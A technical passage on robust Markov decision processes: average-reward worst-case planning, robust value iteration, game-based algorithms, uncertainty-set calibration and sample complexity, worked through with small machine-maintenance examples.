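Even when the transition set is sa-rectangular, other parts of the problem can link state-action pairs. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that finding a policy within a certain small distance of the optimum is NP-hard if nature also picks one of several complete cost tables. It is also NP-hard to decide whether any policy can keep several worst-case costs below their limits.

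Changing the objective can have the same effect. Regret is the difference between the best reward possible under a model and the reward the chosen policy earns under it. A planner that minimizes the largest regret avoids preparing for models in which every policy does badly. But the same row can now lower the reward of both the chosen policy and the policy it is compared with, so one policy's values are no longer enough to find the worst case for each row. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimizing the largest regret is NP-hard for sa-rectangular sets, even if nature only chooses between two next states, each reached with certainty. For the first machine and the intervals above, we can still compute the largest regrets by hand. Gentle running has its largest regret, 0.67 per step, when hard running fails with probability 0.15 and gentle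 running with probability 0.07. Hard running has its largest regret, 0.88 per step, when those probabilities are 0.25 and 0.03, so this criterion also favors gentle running.

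## Worst-case planning for long-run average reward

A policy's robust gain is its lowest gain under any model in the uncertainty set. An average-reward robust planner seeks the policy with the highest robust gain. For the first machine, we only had to compare two worst cases. Larger processes need dynamic programming, which is harder to justify without a discount factor.

### What is lost without discounting

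In a discounted robust problem, each sweep multiplies the distance from the solution by at most γ. At γ = 1, the update is no longer a contraction and its solutions are not unique, as in ordinary value iteration.

There may also be no worst model. A policy's discounted value changes continuously with the transition probabilities, so a closed uncertainty set always contains a model that minimizes it. The gain can change discontinuously, so models in the set may come arbitrarily close to the lowest gain without any of them reaching it. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) gives an example in which the planner has no decisions to make. The process starts in a waiting state with reward 0 and leaves it with probability α at each step, moving either to a bad state with reward −1 per step forever or to a neutral state with reward 0 forever. Nature chooses α and the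 per-step probability β of moving from the waiting state to the bad state, subject to β ≤ α(1 − α).

If α is positive, the process ends up in the bad state with probability β/α, which is at most 1 − α. Nature can therefore bring the gain arbitrarily close to −1 by choosing a small enough α. At α = 0, however, the process never leaves the waiting state and the gain is 0, so no model in the set has a gain of exactly −1.

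With a discount factor, a worst α does exist, because making α too small delays the loss. The worst α is 0.091 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0099 at γ = 0.9999. The corresponding discounted values, multiplied by 1 − γ, are −0.818 and −0.980, and they approach the correct limit of −1. But the worst models approach the model with α = 0, which is harmless. A planner that used this limiting model to evaluate the worst case would get a gain of 0 instead of −1.

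Nature can also change which states the process can reach. Suppose somebody replaces the second machine with probability 0.01 per step after it is destroyed. Full load then has a gain of 0.909. If the uncertainty set allows any replacement probability from 0 to 0.02, nature picks 0 and the robust gain of full load is 0. With a lower limit of 0.001, the robust gain is 0.5. The robust gain therefore depends heavily on the lower limit, which the owner may have little data to estimate.

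### Robust relative value iteration

In *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, published in 2023, Yue Wang and co-authors exclude these cases by assumption. Their uncertainty set is closed and sa-rectangular, and every policy must be unichain under every model in it. They then solve the robust average-reward equation

g + h(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s') h(s') ] for every state s.

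If g and h are a solution, then g is the best robust gain, and the policy that takes the maximizing actions achieves it. Under any model in the set, this policy's reward plus the expected h of the next state is at least g + h(s). Averaging over the policy's stationary distribution cancels h, so its gain is at least g. Under the model made up of the minimizing rows, every action's reward plus expected h is at most g + h(s), so no policy can have a gain above g.

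Robust relative value iteration finds a solution with the same steps as the ordinary version, except at the start of each sweep. There, for each state and action, it finds the row in U(s, a) with the lowest expected value of h and adds that value to the reward. It then records the best action in each state, subtracts the reference state's result and stops once the span of the change in h falls below the tolerance.

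For the first machine, we use the same intervals as before, which cap the failure probability at 0.25 under hard running and 0.07 under gentle running. The reference state is "failed". The smallest and largest changes in a sweep bound the best robust gain, as in ordinary value iteration.

| Sweep | Hard, worst case | Gentle, worst case | Repair | Relative value of working | Bounds on the best robust gain |
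|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 to 10 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 17.3 | 5 | 12.5 | 5 to 7.5 |
| 3 | 19.375 | 19.625 | 6.25 | 13.375 | 6.25 to 7.125 |
| 4 | 20.031 | 20.439 | 6.688 | 13.751 | 6.688 to 7.064 |
| 5 | 20.313 | 20.789 | 6.876 | 13.913 | 6.876 to 7.037 |
| 6 | 20.435 | 20.939 | 6.957 | 13.983 | 6.957 to 7.026 |

The recorded action changes to gentle running in the third sweep. After the fourth sweep, we know that the robust gain of gentle running is at least 6.688, which is more than hard running's 6.667. The values converge to g = 7.018 and h(working) = 14.035.

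The proof of convergence also requires every chain to be aperiodic, although according to the paper, a variant of the algorithm can remove this condition. The unichain assumption is harder to avoid. The second machine violates it if the replacement probability can be 0, because under half load an intact machine then stays intact forever and a destroyed one stays destroyed.

The experiments compare robust and ordinary planners on randomly generated processes with 20 states. The robust planners find policies with higher worst-case gains for contamination, total-variation and Kullback–Leibler sets. This confirms that the algorithms work, though the result is expected because the robust planners maximize the worst case. The sets are also very large. In the contamination set, for example, an adversary can choose the next state 40 percent of the time. The experiments do not measure how much reward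 the robust policies give up when the nominal model is correct.

### Discount factors that approach 1

An older approach, which Tewari and Bartlett introduced in 2007 for interval sets, solves discounted robust problems with discount factors γ increasingly close to 1. The worst case over an interval set can be found among finitely many models, those at the corners of the set. As γ approaches 1, each model's discounted value, multiplied by 1 − γ, approaches its gain, so the lowest of these finitely many values approaches the lowest gain. Tewari and Bartlett also showed that some policy is robustly optimal for every γ close enough to 1.

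A curved set, such as a Kullback–Leibler ball, can have infinitely many worst models, and the discounted values of some may approach their gains arbitrarily slowly. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* proves that the convergence is uniform under a unichain assumption. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that, without this assumption, the worst discounted values still approach the robust gain for every closed sa-rectangular set.

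Tewari and Bartlett's algorithm performs one robust sweep at each discount factor. The 2023 version uses γ = (t + 1)/(t + 2) in sweep t, counting from 0, and multiplies the rewards by 1 − γ. Multiplying both sides of this update by t + 2 turns it into a plain undiscounted sweep. After t sweeps, the algorithm's values are therefore those of plain robust value iteration divided by t + 1, which is why it converges slowly. After six sweeps for the first machine, it estimates the robust gain as 6.54 from the working state and 4.54 from the failed one, while relative value iteration has already bounded it between 6.957 and 7.026.

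Grand-Clément and colleagues measured the error on four test problems with 20 states each. In machine replacement, forest management and randomly generated processes, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/t over 1,000 iterations, where t is the iteration number. In the treatment-planning problem, the error of methods that perform one sweep per iteration fell more like 1/√t. Solving the whole discounted problem at each discount factor kept the 1/t rate but required more computation per iteration. The researchers could not prove a rate for any of these methods.

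In principle, solving one discounted problem with γ close enough to 1 also solves the average-reward problem. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that every closed sa-rectangular set has a threshold below 1, above which any deterministic policy that is robustly optimal for the discounted problem also has the highest robust gain. For the first machine with the intervals above, the threshold is 20/23, about 0.870. No practical method is known for finding the threshold in general. A formula exists for sets with finitely many corners, but its values are too close to 1 to be useful even in very small examples.

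Each large γ has an optimal policy, but there may be no single policy that is exactly optimal for all of them. Grand-Clément and colleagues construct two actions whose uncertainty sets have curved boundaries that cross infinitely often. As γ approaches 1, the worst-case transition row moves along these boundaries, and the better action keeps changing. The difference in reward per step becomes negligible, so for any ε > 0, a deterministic policy with the highest robust gain is within ε per step of optimal once γ is close enough to 1.

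This endless switching cannot occur with "definable" sets, which are built from polynomials and exponentials and include l1, Kullback–Leibler and Wasserstein balls. For these sets, the robust values of two policies, as functions of γ, can cross only finitely many times unless they are equal over a whole range of γ. So if a definable set is also sa-rectangular, as is usual, some deterministic policy is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1.

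### When an optimal policy exists

The 2023 equation and Tewari and Bartlett's algorithm are limited to stationary policies, which have no memory. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, for closed sa-rectangular sets, some stationary deterministic policy has the highest robust gain among all policies, including those that use the whole history or choose actions at random. This is true even if the set contains no worst model.

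Their proof starts with sets that have finitely many corners. The problem is then a turn-based game with finitely many moves for each side, and a 1969 theorem by Liggett and Lippman guarantees an optimal deterministic policy. For a general set, the proof picks one model for each deterministic policy, under which the policy's gain is within ε of its robust gain. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the mixtures of the chosen rows form a smaller set with finitely many corners. Some deterministic policy is optimal for the smaller set, and its robust gain in the full set is at most ε lower than in the smaller one. No policy has a higher robust gain in the full set than in the smaller one, so this policy is within ε of optimal for the full set. As ε shrinks, at least one of the finitely many policies must stay within ε of optimal every time, and that policy is exactly optimal.

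With s-rectangular sets, where nature picks all of a state's rows together, an optimal policy may not exist. In one of Grand-Clément and colleagues' examples, the owner of a failed machine can wait for a free repair, which arrives with probability 1 − p at each step, or try a risky fix, which succeeds with probability p and otherwise destroys the machine. A repaired machine earns 1 per step forever, and nature chooses p. If the owner tries the fix with probability ε at each step, the chance of destroying the machine is ε(1 − p)/(1 − p + εp), which is never more than ε, so the robust gain is at least 1 − ε. A smaller ε gives a better guarantee, but at ε = 0 the owner waits forever if p = 1 and earns nothing. Policies can therefore have robust gains arbitrarily close to 1, but none reaches 1.

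In other cases, an optimal policy exists but has to change over time. The standard example is the Big Match, a game that Gillette introduced in 1957. Nature fixes a probability p in advance. Each day, an owner decides whether to continue a business or stop. Continuing earns 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Stopping is final, and afterward the owner earns 1 per day forever with probability 1 − p, or nothing forever with probability p.

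If the owner never stops, the worst case is p = 0 and the gain is 0. If the owner stops with the same positive probability every day, the business is certain to stop eventually, so the worst case is p = 1 and the gain is again 0. Every stationary policy therefore has a robust gain of 0. But suppose the owner tosses a fair coin on the first day, stops if it lands heads, and otherwise continues forever. The expected gain is (1 − p)/2 + p/2, which is 0.5 for every p. No policy can guarantee more, because both actions yield a gain of 0.5 when p = 0.5.

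This problem does not show up under discounting. For every γ, the discounted version of the Big Match has an optimal stationary policy, but that policy's robust gain is 0. A discount factor close to 1 can therefore safely replace average reward with sa-rectangular sets, but not with s-rectangular ones.

### Solving the problem as a game

In *Solving Long-run Average Reward Robust MDPs via Stochastic Games*, Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues (2023) turn the game in the existence proof into an algorithm. They assume an sa-rectangular set in which each U(s, a) is a polytope, meaning the set of all mixtures of finitely many corner rows. In each state s, the planner chooses an action a. The game then moves to an intermediate state (s, a), where nature chooses a corner of U(s, a), and the next state is drawn from that row. One step of the original process takes two moves in the game, so they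 double the reward for the planner's move and give none for nature's. The best long-run average is then the same in both problems.

The game has to list every corner of the uncertainty set. With 20 possible next states, a contamination set has at most 20 corners, one for each state to which nature can send the process. A small l1 ball has 380 if all nominal probabilities are positive, one for each ordered pair of states between which nature can move probability. But if each of the 20 probabilities can lie between 0 and 0.1, each corner has ten probabilities equal to 0.1 and the rest equal to 0, which gives 184,756 corners for a single action.

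Given this list, deciding whether the best robust gain reaches a certain level is in both NP and coNP, meaning that "yes" and "no" answers both have short proofs that can be checked quickly. To prove a "yes", we supply a deterministic policy that reaches the level. Once that policy is fixed, finding nature's best reply means solving an ordinary Markov decision process, which linear programming does in polynomial time. To prove a "no", we supply nature's choice of corners and calculate the planner's best reply. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding the answer, but there is a randomized algorithm whose expected running time grows roughly like 2^√S, where S is the number of states.

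Chatterjee and colleagues' method, robust polytopic policy iteration, starts with a discount factor of γ = 1/2. It solves the discounted game, then tests whether the two resulting policies are also optimal for average reward by computing nature's best reply to the planner's policy and the planner's best reply to nature's policy. If both replies lead to the same gain, neither side can improve and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it halves the distance between γ and 1 and repeats the process.

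For the first machine, the method chooses hard running at γ = 0.5. The worst model for this policy gives a gain of 6.667, while the best policy for that model gives 7.018, so the test fails. It fails again at γ = 0.75. At γ = 0.875, the method chooses gentle running, both gains are 7.018, and the method stops. Because the test checks average reward directly, the method does not need the threshold of 0.870.

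Chatterjee and colleagues compared policy iteration with the value iteration method that raises the discount factor at every sweep. The test problem was a slippery grid in which nature could increase the probability of moving to one neighboring cell by up to 0.2. They used nine grid sizes, from 2 by 2 to 10 by 10, and treated holes in the ice as walls to make the process unichain. On the eight grids that both methods solved, policy iteration took 5.8 seconds on average and value iteration took 2,341.5 seconds. On the largest grid, policy iteration took 23.7 seconds and value iteration did not finish within the time limit. With real holes, which trap the agent forever, policy iteration solved every grid in less than four minutes.

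Part of this advantage comes from the choice of competitor and stopping rule. Value iteration had to run until its values were within 0.001 of the answer from policy iteration. Its error falls only in proportion to 1/t on most problems, so it may have found the right policy much earlier. Robust relative value iteration was faster than policy iteration on the contamination problems, which met its assumptions. Chatterjee and colleagues did not run it on the grids because the grids did not meet those assumptions. Robust relative value iteration is therefore the better choice for a unichain, aperiodic process, while policy iteration also works for processes with traps.

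### Equations without the unichain assumption

The robust average-reward equation can have a solution even when some policies are not unichain. In *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, Wang and Si (2025) prove that, for both s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets, a solution exists exactly when the span of the optimal robust discounted values stays below some fixed limit for all γ. If a solution exists, its g is the best robust gain that a stationary policy can guarantee from any starting state.

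One sufficient condition is that, whatever stationary policy the planner fixes, the decision process that nature then faces is weakly communicating, which roughly means that nature can move the process between states. The set of rows and the planner's set of allowed action probabilities must also be closed. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and nature can drive the process from the best state to the worst one in 50 steps on average. The worst-case value of the best state then exceeds that of the worst state by at most 50, whatever the discount factor, because nature could first move the process to the worst state and then act as if it had started there.

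Another condition requires every model in the set to be weakly communicating, so that the planner can leave a poor region whichever model nature has picked. For closed sa-rectangular sets, this condition also guarantees a solution if the planner may choose single actions. For s-rectangular sets, it guarantees a solution if the planner's and nature's sets of choices also contain all mixtures of their members.

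Wang and Si point out that any l1 or Wasserstein ball with a positive radius meets the first condition, because it contains models in which every state can follow every other. But a solution is not always helpful. For example, the faulty table for the second machine gives destruction and replacement zero probability. An l1 ball of radius 0.002 around this table allows a destruction probability of up to 0.001 per step under either load. The equation then has the solution g = 0 and h(intact) = 1,000. Both loads have a robust gain of 0, and full load is optimal in the equation only because it earns more before the machine fails.

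When the best robust gain depends on the starting state, the planner needs separate equations for gain and bias. Wang and Atia derived them in September 2026 for closed sa-rectangular sets, with g now holding one entry per state:

g(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s') g(s'),

g(s) + h(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + min over p of Σ p(s') h(s') ].

The second equation limits the planner to actions that achieve the maximum in the first equation. For each of these actions, it limits nature to rows that achieve the minimum in the first equation.

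The gain has to come first because it matters at every future step. Suppose the robot on the summit between valleys with gains of 4 and 6 gets an immediate reward of 100 for taking the left path, but nature can then make it slide into the poorer valley with a probability of up to 0.6. The right path gives no immediate reward but limits this probability to 0.5. The worst-case gains are 4.8 and 5, so the planner takes the right path, because a one-time reward cannot make up for losing 0.2 per step forever. Nature likewise chooses a lower future gain over any one-time reduction in reward. Wang and Atia give examples in which dropping the restriction for either the planner or nature leads to a wrong gain.

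Any finite solution gives the correct robust gain from every state, along with a deterministic policy that achieves it against every strategy of nature. But a finite solution may not exist, as the earlier example with the waiting state shows. The robust gains there are −1 from the waiting and bad states and 0 from the neutral state. In the waiting state, only the row with α = 0 achieves the minimum in the first equation, because any other row gives the neutral state some probability. With α = 0 the process stays in the waiting state, so the second equation becomes −1 + h = 0 + h, which no finite h satisfies.

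A finite solution exists only if nature can attain the worst gain with a fixed model and the total reward during the transition to long-run behavior has a lower bound across nature's choices. Polytopes always meet these conditions, as do sets whose positive probabilities cannot become arbitrarily small. Without a finite solution, the planner can still approximate the gain by running plain robust value iteration and dividing the values by the number of sweeps. Wang and Atia prove that the result approaches the best robust gain for every closed sa-rectangular set.

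Their planning algorithm adapts anchored value iteration and, like the two-phase method for ordinary multichain processes, allows for gains that differ between states. If a finite solution exists, the estimated gains converge to the correct ones. After finitely many sweeps, every policy it returns has the highest robust gain from every state. The number of sweeps needed depends on the process, and for some curved sets the error in the estimated gains shrinks more slowly than any chosen power of 1/t.

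### A fixed model or a changing one

So far, it has made little difference whether nature picks one model for all time or a new one at every step. For closed sa-rectangular sets, Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that the best robust gain is the same in both cases, even if nature reacts to the whole history. In the unichain setting of *Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Velasquez and colleagues (2024) also find that fixed and time-varying models have the same worst case. Nature can make every action as bad as possible at once, so knowing the worst model would not improve the planner's guarantee. Learning can still raise the actual reward if the true model is better than the worst one.

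With s-rectangular sets, the difference can be large. In an example by Wang and Si, a process alternates between a start state with reward 0 and either a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward −1. One of two actions in the start state leads to the good state and the other to the bad state, but the planner doesn't know which. If nature fixes this once, the planner can learn the correct action by trying one, for a gain of 0.5. If nature can swap the actions before each choice, the planner can do no better than toss a fair coin, for a gain of 0. A planner without memory also gets at most 0 when the model is fixed, because it can't use what it has seen. The robust average-reward equation gives 0 here, so it underestimates what a planner with memory can guarantee against a fixed model.

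Wang and Si prove a general version of this result. If the model stays fixed and every model in the set is weakly communicating, the best guarantee is the lowest value of g*(P) over the set, where g*(P) is the best gain achievable when P is known. A learning algorithm can come arbitrarily close to this guarantee because its total loss from mistakes grows more slowly than the number of steps, so its loss per step goes to zero. Weak communication rules out irreversible mistakes such as destroying the second machine. The long-run average does not reflect how long the learning takes, which may matter a great deal to the owner.

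The gain the owner can guarantee in the Big Match also depends on whether nature can change p. If p is fixed, the owner can guarantee 0.5 by tossing a coin on the first day. If nature can change p, it can reduce this policy's gain to 0 by setting p = 1 on the first day and p = 0 afterward. Any policy that depends only on the date has a worst-case gain of 0 against a nature that reacts to the history. In 1968, Blackwell and Ferguson showed that an owner who also reacts to the history can guarantee a gain as close to 0.5 as desired.

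The learning argument does not use rectangularity, so it also applies to sets that link the rows of different states, the subject of *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (March 2026). Suppose the first machine will get either cheap or heavy-duty spare parts for the rest of its life. Heavy-duty parts fail less often under hard running but are scarce, so repairs take longer.

| Parts | Hard running fails | Gentle running fails | Repair succeeds | Gain, hard | Gain, gentle |
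|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 6.667 | 7.018 |
| Heavy-duty | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 7.500 | 6.857 |

Always running the machine gently guarantees a long-run average reward of 6.857. The best memoryless policy runs it hard with probability 0.138 whenever it is working, and guarantees 6.957. An owner who infers from the breakdowns and repairs which parts are in use, and then chooses the better action for those parts, can guarantee 7.018.

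Replacing this linked set with the smallest rectangular set around it lowers the guarantee to 6.486, which is too pessimistic if the type of parts never changes. But if the type can change at every step, the worst case is cheap parts while the machine works and heavy-duty parts during repairs, and 6.486 is the correct guarantee.

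## Choosing the uncertainty set and paying for it

Someone has to choose the uncertainty set that a robust planner uses. If the set is too small, it may leave out the true model. If it is too large, it includes models that nobody has reason to expect, and planning for them makes the guaranteed performance too low to be useful.

### From counts to a radius

The standard choice is an l1 ball around each estimated row. For a row with n observations, Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give the radius

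√( (2/n) ln(K 2^S / δ) ),

where K is the number of rows in the table, S is the number of states and δ is the accepted chance of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every true row then lies in its ball.

The formula comes from bounding the record's error for every group of next states. The l1 distance between two rows is twice the largest difference in the probability they give to any group. By Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, the chance that the record overstates a particular group's probability by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Adding up these chances over the 2^S groups in each of the K rows gives the formula. Halving the radius takes four times as many observations. With many states, the radius grows like √(S/n), so doubling the number of states requires about twice as many observations of each row to keep the same radius.

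Suppose the owner of the first machine tries each of its three rows n times, and the recorded frequencies happen to match the true probabilities exactly. With δ = 0.05, the sets give these guarantees:

| Trials of each row | Largest error allowed in each probability | Robust gain of gentle running | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.166 | 4.86 | 7.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.052 | 6.51 | 7.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 7.03 | 7.27 |

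The robust planner chooses gentle running in all three cases, but with 100 trials it can guarantee only two thirds of what the machine will actually earn.

### Why covering every row is more than the guarantee needs

The guarantee is low partly because the sets must contain every true row at once. The earlier proof for the robust average-reward equation guarantees one policy's gain under a much weaker condition. In each row the policy uses, the worst expected value of the robust bias h over the set must be no higher than its expected value under the true row. The guarantee can therefore hold even if the set excludes the true row.

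An example row by Petrik and Russell has three possible next states, which occurred 3, 2 and 5 times in ten trials. The estimated row is therefore (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). Suppose the next states have values 0, 0 and 1, so the estimated expected value is 0.5, and we want a lower bound with 90 percent confidence:

- The l1 ball for this one row has radius √(0.2 ln 80) = 0.936. Nature can move 0.468 of the probability to a state with value 0, which leaves an expected value of 0.032.
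- If we had fixed these three values before seeing the data, only the third state's probability would matter. Hoeffding's inequality for that single probability gives a lower bound of 0.161.
- A Bayesian planner starts with a prior distribution over possible rows and updates it with the counts. If the prior treats all rows as equally likely, the third probability exceeds 0.288 with 90 percent probability.

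The values come from solving the robust problem, which already requires a set, so Petrik and Russell build the set iteratively. Their method builds a set that is safe for a few candidate value functions, solves the robust problem, adds the new value function to the candidates, and repeats until the set is safe for the value function it produces. This loop may never finish, in which case the planner can use ordinary Bayesian regions for the rows that still fail the safety test.

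Petrik and Russell tested uncertainty sets at 95 percent confidence on one transition row with five next states. At that level, a set's bound may exceed the true value 5 percent of the time. The usual sets never failed in this way in 200 simulated datasets, while Petrik and Russell's sets failed about 5 percent of the time. On complete decision processes, even their sets never failed, so they were still larger than necessary.

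The excess width grows with the number of states. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) compares Bayesian regions that contain the whole row of transition probabilities with sets that only have to bound the expected value under that row. With plenty of data, 50 states and 95 percent confidence, the Bayesian regions must be about five times as wide as the sets in at least one direction.

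An uncertainty set's shape matters as well as its size. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which two next states each bring a reward of 0.25 and a rare third one brings −1. It compares two sets of about the same volume, each with an 80 percent chance of containing the true transition probabilities. The set that weights errors in all three probabilities equally guarantees a reward of −0.06, while the set that limits errors in the rare state's probability more tightly guarantees 0.16.

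### What the guarantee means

If the true model lies in the set, the chosen policy's true gain is at least its robust gain. The policy may still not be the best one for the true model, and some months may fall below the guaranteed average. The 95 percent confidence covers only sampling error. It assumes that the observations came from the process the policy will run in, that the table has the right states and that nobody altered the record.

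Suppose somebody has changed the recorded failure probability of hard running from 0.20 to 0.10, and the robust planner allows this entry to be wrong by 0.05. The worst case it considers is 0.15, for which hard running has a gain of 7.692. Gentle running has a gain of 7.273, so the planner chooses hard running. The true probability of 0.20 lies outside the uncertainty set, and the machine earns 7.143 per step, which is 0.130 less than gentle running would earn and 0.549 less than the guaranteed 7.692.

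A larger radius helps only if the planner applies it to the right row. If the rows for gentle running and repair are exact, an allowance of more than 0.0875 for hard running makes the planner choose gentle running, even if the set doesn't contain the true value. But if the planner gives both ways of running the machine the same allowance x, the worst-case gains are 5/(0.6 + x) and 4/(0.55 + x) for hard and gentle running respectively, and the planner chooses hard running for every x. More records from the same source make the problem worse, because the formula then shrinks the set around the wrong center.

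The radius can therefore allow for sampling error and for a difference between the recorded process and the real one. Only the allowance for sampling error should shrink as data accumulate. No amount of data from the recorded process can determine how large the other allowance needs to be. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes the related point that choosing a set takes some prior knowledge of the nominal process and of how it may shift.

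### The price of caution

If the nominal model is right, a robust policy may earn less than an ordinary one. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) bounds this loss. Let σ be half the l1 radius, which is the most probability that can move in any row, and let H₀ be the span of the optimal bias in the nominal model. In the unichain case, some optimal policy for the nominal model has a robust gain at most σH₀ below its nominal gain.

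The robust policy's worst-case gain is at least as good as that, and its gain under the nominal model is at least its worst-case gain. When the nominal model is right, the robust policy therefore gains at most σH₀ less per step than the ordinary policy. The same bound limits how far the ordinary policy's worst-case gain can fall below the robust policy's, so the choice between the two planners hardly matters when σH₀ is small.

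With the earlier file that lists 0.18 for hard running, the owner loses 0.080 per step by planning cautiously if the file is right, but gains 0.168 if both failure probabilities are at their upper limits.

Published experiments mostly measure the benefit of robust planning. Wang and Atia compare ordinary and robust planners on three small multichain models. The ordinary policies have worst-case gains of −2, −1 and 0.1, and the robust ones reach 0, −0.075 and 0.4. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) trains policies on one version of a five-state process and tests them on increasingly altered versions. The ordinary policy's reward drops sharply as the alteration grows, and every robust policy does better than it once the alteration exceeds 0.6. This result does not show that robust policies would do better under smaller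 changes.

Oversized sets can hurt even someone who cares only about bad cases. Lobo and colleagues computed policies from limited data and scored each by the fifth percentile of its expected return over a separate sample of plausible models. In a stock-control problem with 30 states and 30 actions, policies from sets based on Hoeffding's inequality scored 0, those from Bayesian l1 balls scored 370, and those from a method without explicit sets scored 458.

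For one-off decisions, researchers have tried to choose the size of the uncertainty set by its consequences. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) weighs the chance that the outcome falls outside the set against regret. But better calibration need not produce better decisions. In tests on inventory ordering and investment portfolios, *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) found that calibrating the radius changed reliability far more than regret or financial results. The calibration also failed under some important shifts in the data.

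### How many samples robust planning needs

Robustness can also require extra data. Most theoretical work fixes the radius in advance and examines how many samples of the nominal process a planner needs to come within ε of the best worst-case reward. In the table, rewards lie between 0 and 1, A is the number of actions, H_σ is the span of the optimal robust bias, and p is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

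| Problem | Set | Total samples |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted | l1 balls, each moving up to σ | SA min{1/σ, 1/(1 − γ)} / ((1 − γ)² ε²) |
| Discounted | KL balls with radius of at least ln(1/p) | SA/p |
| Average reward, unichain | l1 balls, each moving at most σ | SA (min{H₀, H_σ} + σH_σ²) / ε² |
| Average reward, weakly communicating | KL, l1 and Wasserstein balls, among others | SA H_σ² / (p² ε²) |

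*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives the discounted results. For l1 balls, the robust problem can need fewer samples than the ordinary one, which takes SA/((1 − γ)³ ε²). With σ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the robust problem needs about a tenth as many. Nature can send the process to its worst state with probability σ at every step, so a good state's advantage lasts only about 1/σ steps, and errors have less time to add up.

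Once the radius of a KL ball reaches ln(1/p), nature can make any possible next state certain. Planning then requires only the set of possible transitions, not their probabilities, so the number of samples needed no longer depends on ε.

For average reward, Yang, Chen and Chi prove that the third row of the table is the best possible rate when ε is small compared with σH₀. When ε is larger than σH₀, the term σH_σ² disappears, because a policy that is optimal for the nominal model is already good enough. With both spans equal to 100 and a small ε, σ = 0.001 adds 10 percent to the number of samples, while σ = 0.1 multiplies it by eleven. One of their methods does not require the spans as input. It chooses the discount factor from the data, as Zurek and Chen's method does for ordinary planning, and also chooses between ordinary and robust policies.

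This result assumes that every policy is unichain under every model in the set. Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, assume weak communication instead, and their bound also covers s-rectangular sets. For KL balls, they limit the radius so that nature cannot delete any transition. This generality adds to their bound a factor of 1/p², which is 400 for the first machine. Evaluating a given policy is simpler. Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal (2025), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, show that its robust gain can be estimated from a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

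*Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) shows that, for discounted problems with a fixed amount of data, choosing a smaller radius for the uncertainty set gives a tighter error bound but less confidence that the bound holds.

### Other ways to be cautious

Several other criteria use the same information for a different purpose:

| Criterion | What the planner maximizes | What the owner must supply |
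|---|---|---|
| Worst case | The lowest gain over the set | A set |
| Percentile | The gain that the policy reaches with probability 1 − δ | A probability distribution over models |
| Baseline regret | The smallest improvement over a trusted policy | A set and the trusted policy |
| Regularized | The lowest gain after a penalty on unlikely models | The size of the penalty |

In 2010, Delage and Mannor proved that optimizing the percentile criterion is NP-hard. The criterion avoids the excess caution of sets that cover everything. In one example, each row of the first machine is tried 100 times, the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities, and the prior treats all rows as equally likely. The gain of gentle running then exceeds about 6.6 with 95 percent probability, while the l1 balls guaranteed only 4.86 from the same data. The criterion doesn't limit how bad the remaining 5 percent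 of models can be, and its answer depends on the prior.

Behzadian and colleagues approximate the percentile criterion with a robust planner, choosing the shapes of its uncertainty sets. The method by Lobo and colleagues that scored 458 replaces the minimum in the robust Bellman update with a low percentile of the expected next value. The result is a lower bound on the percentile criterion if the confidence level in each state is 1 − δ/S.

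In 2016, Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow proposed minimizing regret against a baseline policy. The planner switches from the baseline only if the new policy is better under every model in the set. With the earlier intervals for the two failure probabilities, an owner who now runs the machine hard keeps doing so, because gentle running could be worse by 0.67 per step. An owner who now runs it gently also keeps doing so.

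A switch meets the criterion more easily when an error affects both policies alike. If the repair probability is the only uncertain quantity and lies between 0.3 and 0.5, the worst-case gain of gentle running falls to 6.857. But gentle running beats hard running by at least 0.130 at every probability in that range, so the owner can safely switch to it.

Regularized robust planning lets nature choose any row, with no fixed boundary, but adds a penalty of λ for each unit of probability moved. Nature then moves probability only from states whose value exceeds the lowest value by more than λ. This in effect caps every next state's value at λ above the lowest. A small λ makes the planner more pessimistic, but doesn't necessarily make it run the machine more gently. With λ = 10, the loss from a breakdown stays below the 13.33 that makes gentle running worthwhile, so the planner runs the machine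 hard even when its table is right. In the 2025 experiments on altered processes, policies computed with a penalty performed much like those computed with a fixed set.

### When errors are not adversarial

The main objection to planning for the worst case is that sampling errors are unlikely to all be harmful at once. If the errors in two rows are independent, the chance that both exceed their own 95 percent limits in the harmful direction is only 0.25 percent, yet planning with a rectangular set assumes that every row is at its worst simultaneously. For the first machine, ordinary planning from 100 trials of each row loses only 0.05 per step on average, so a more cautious plan could improve on it only slightly.

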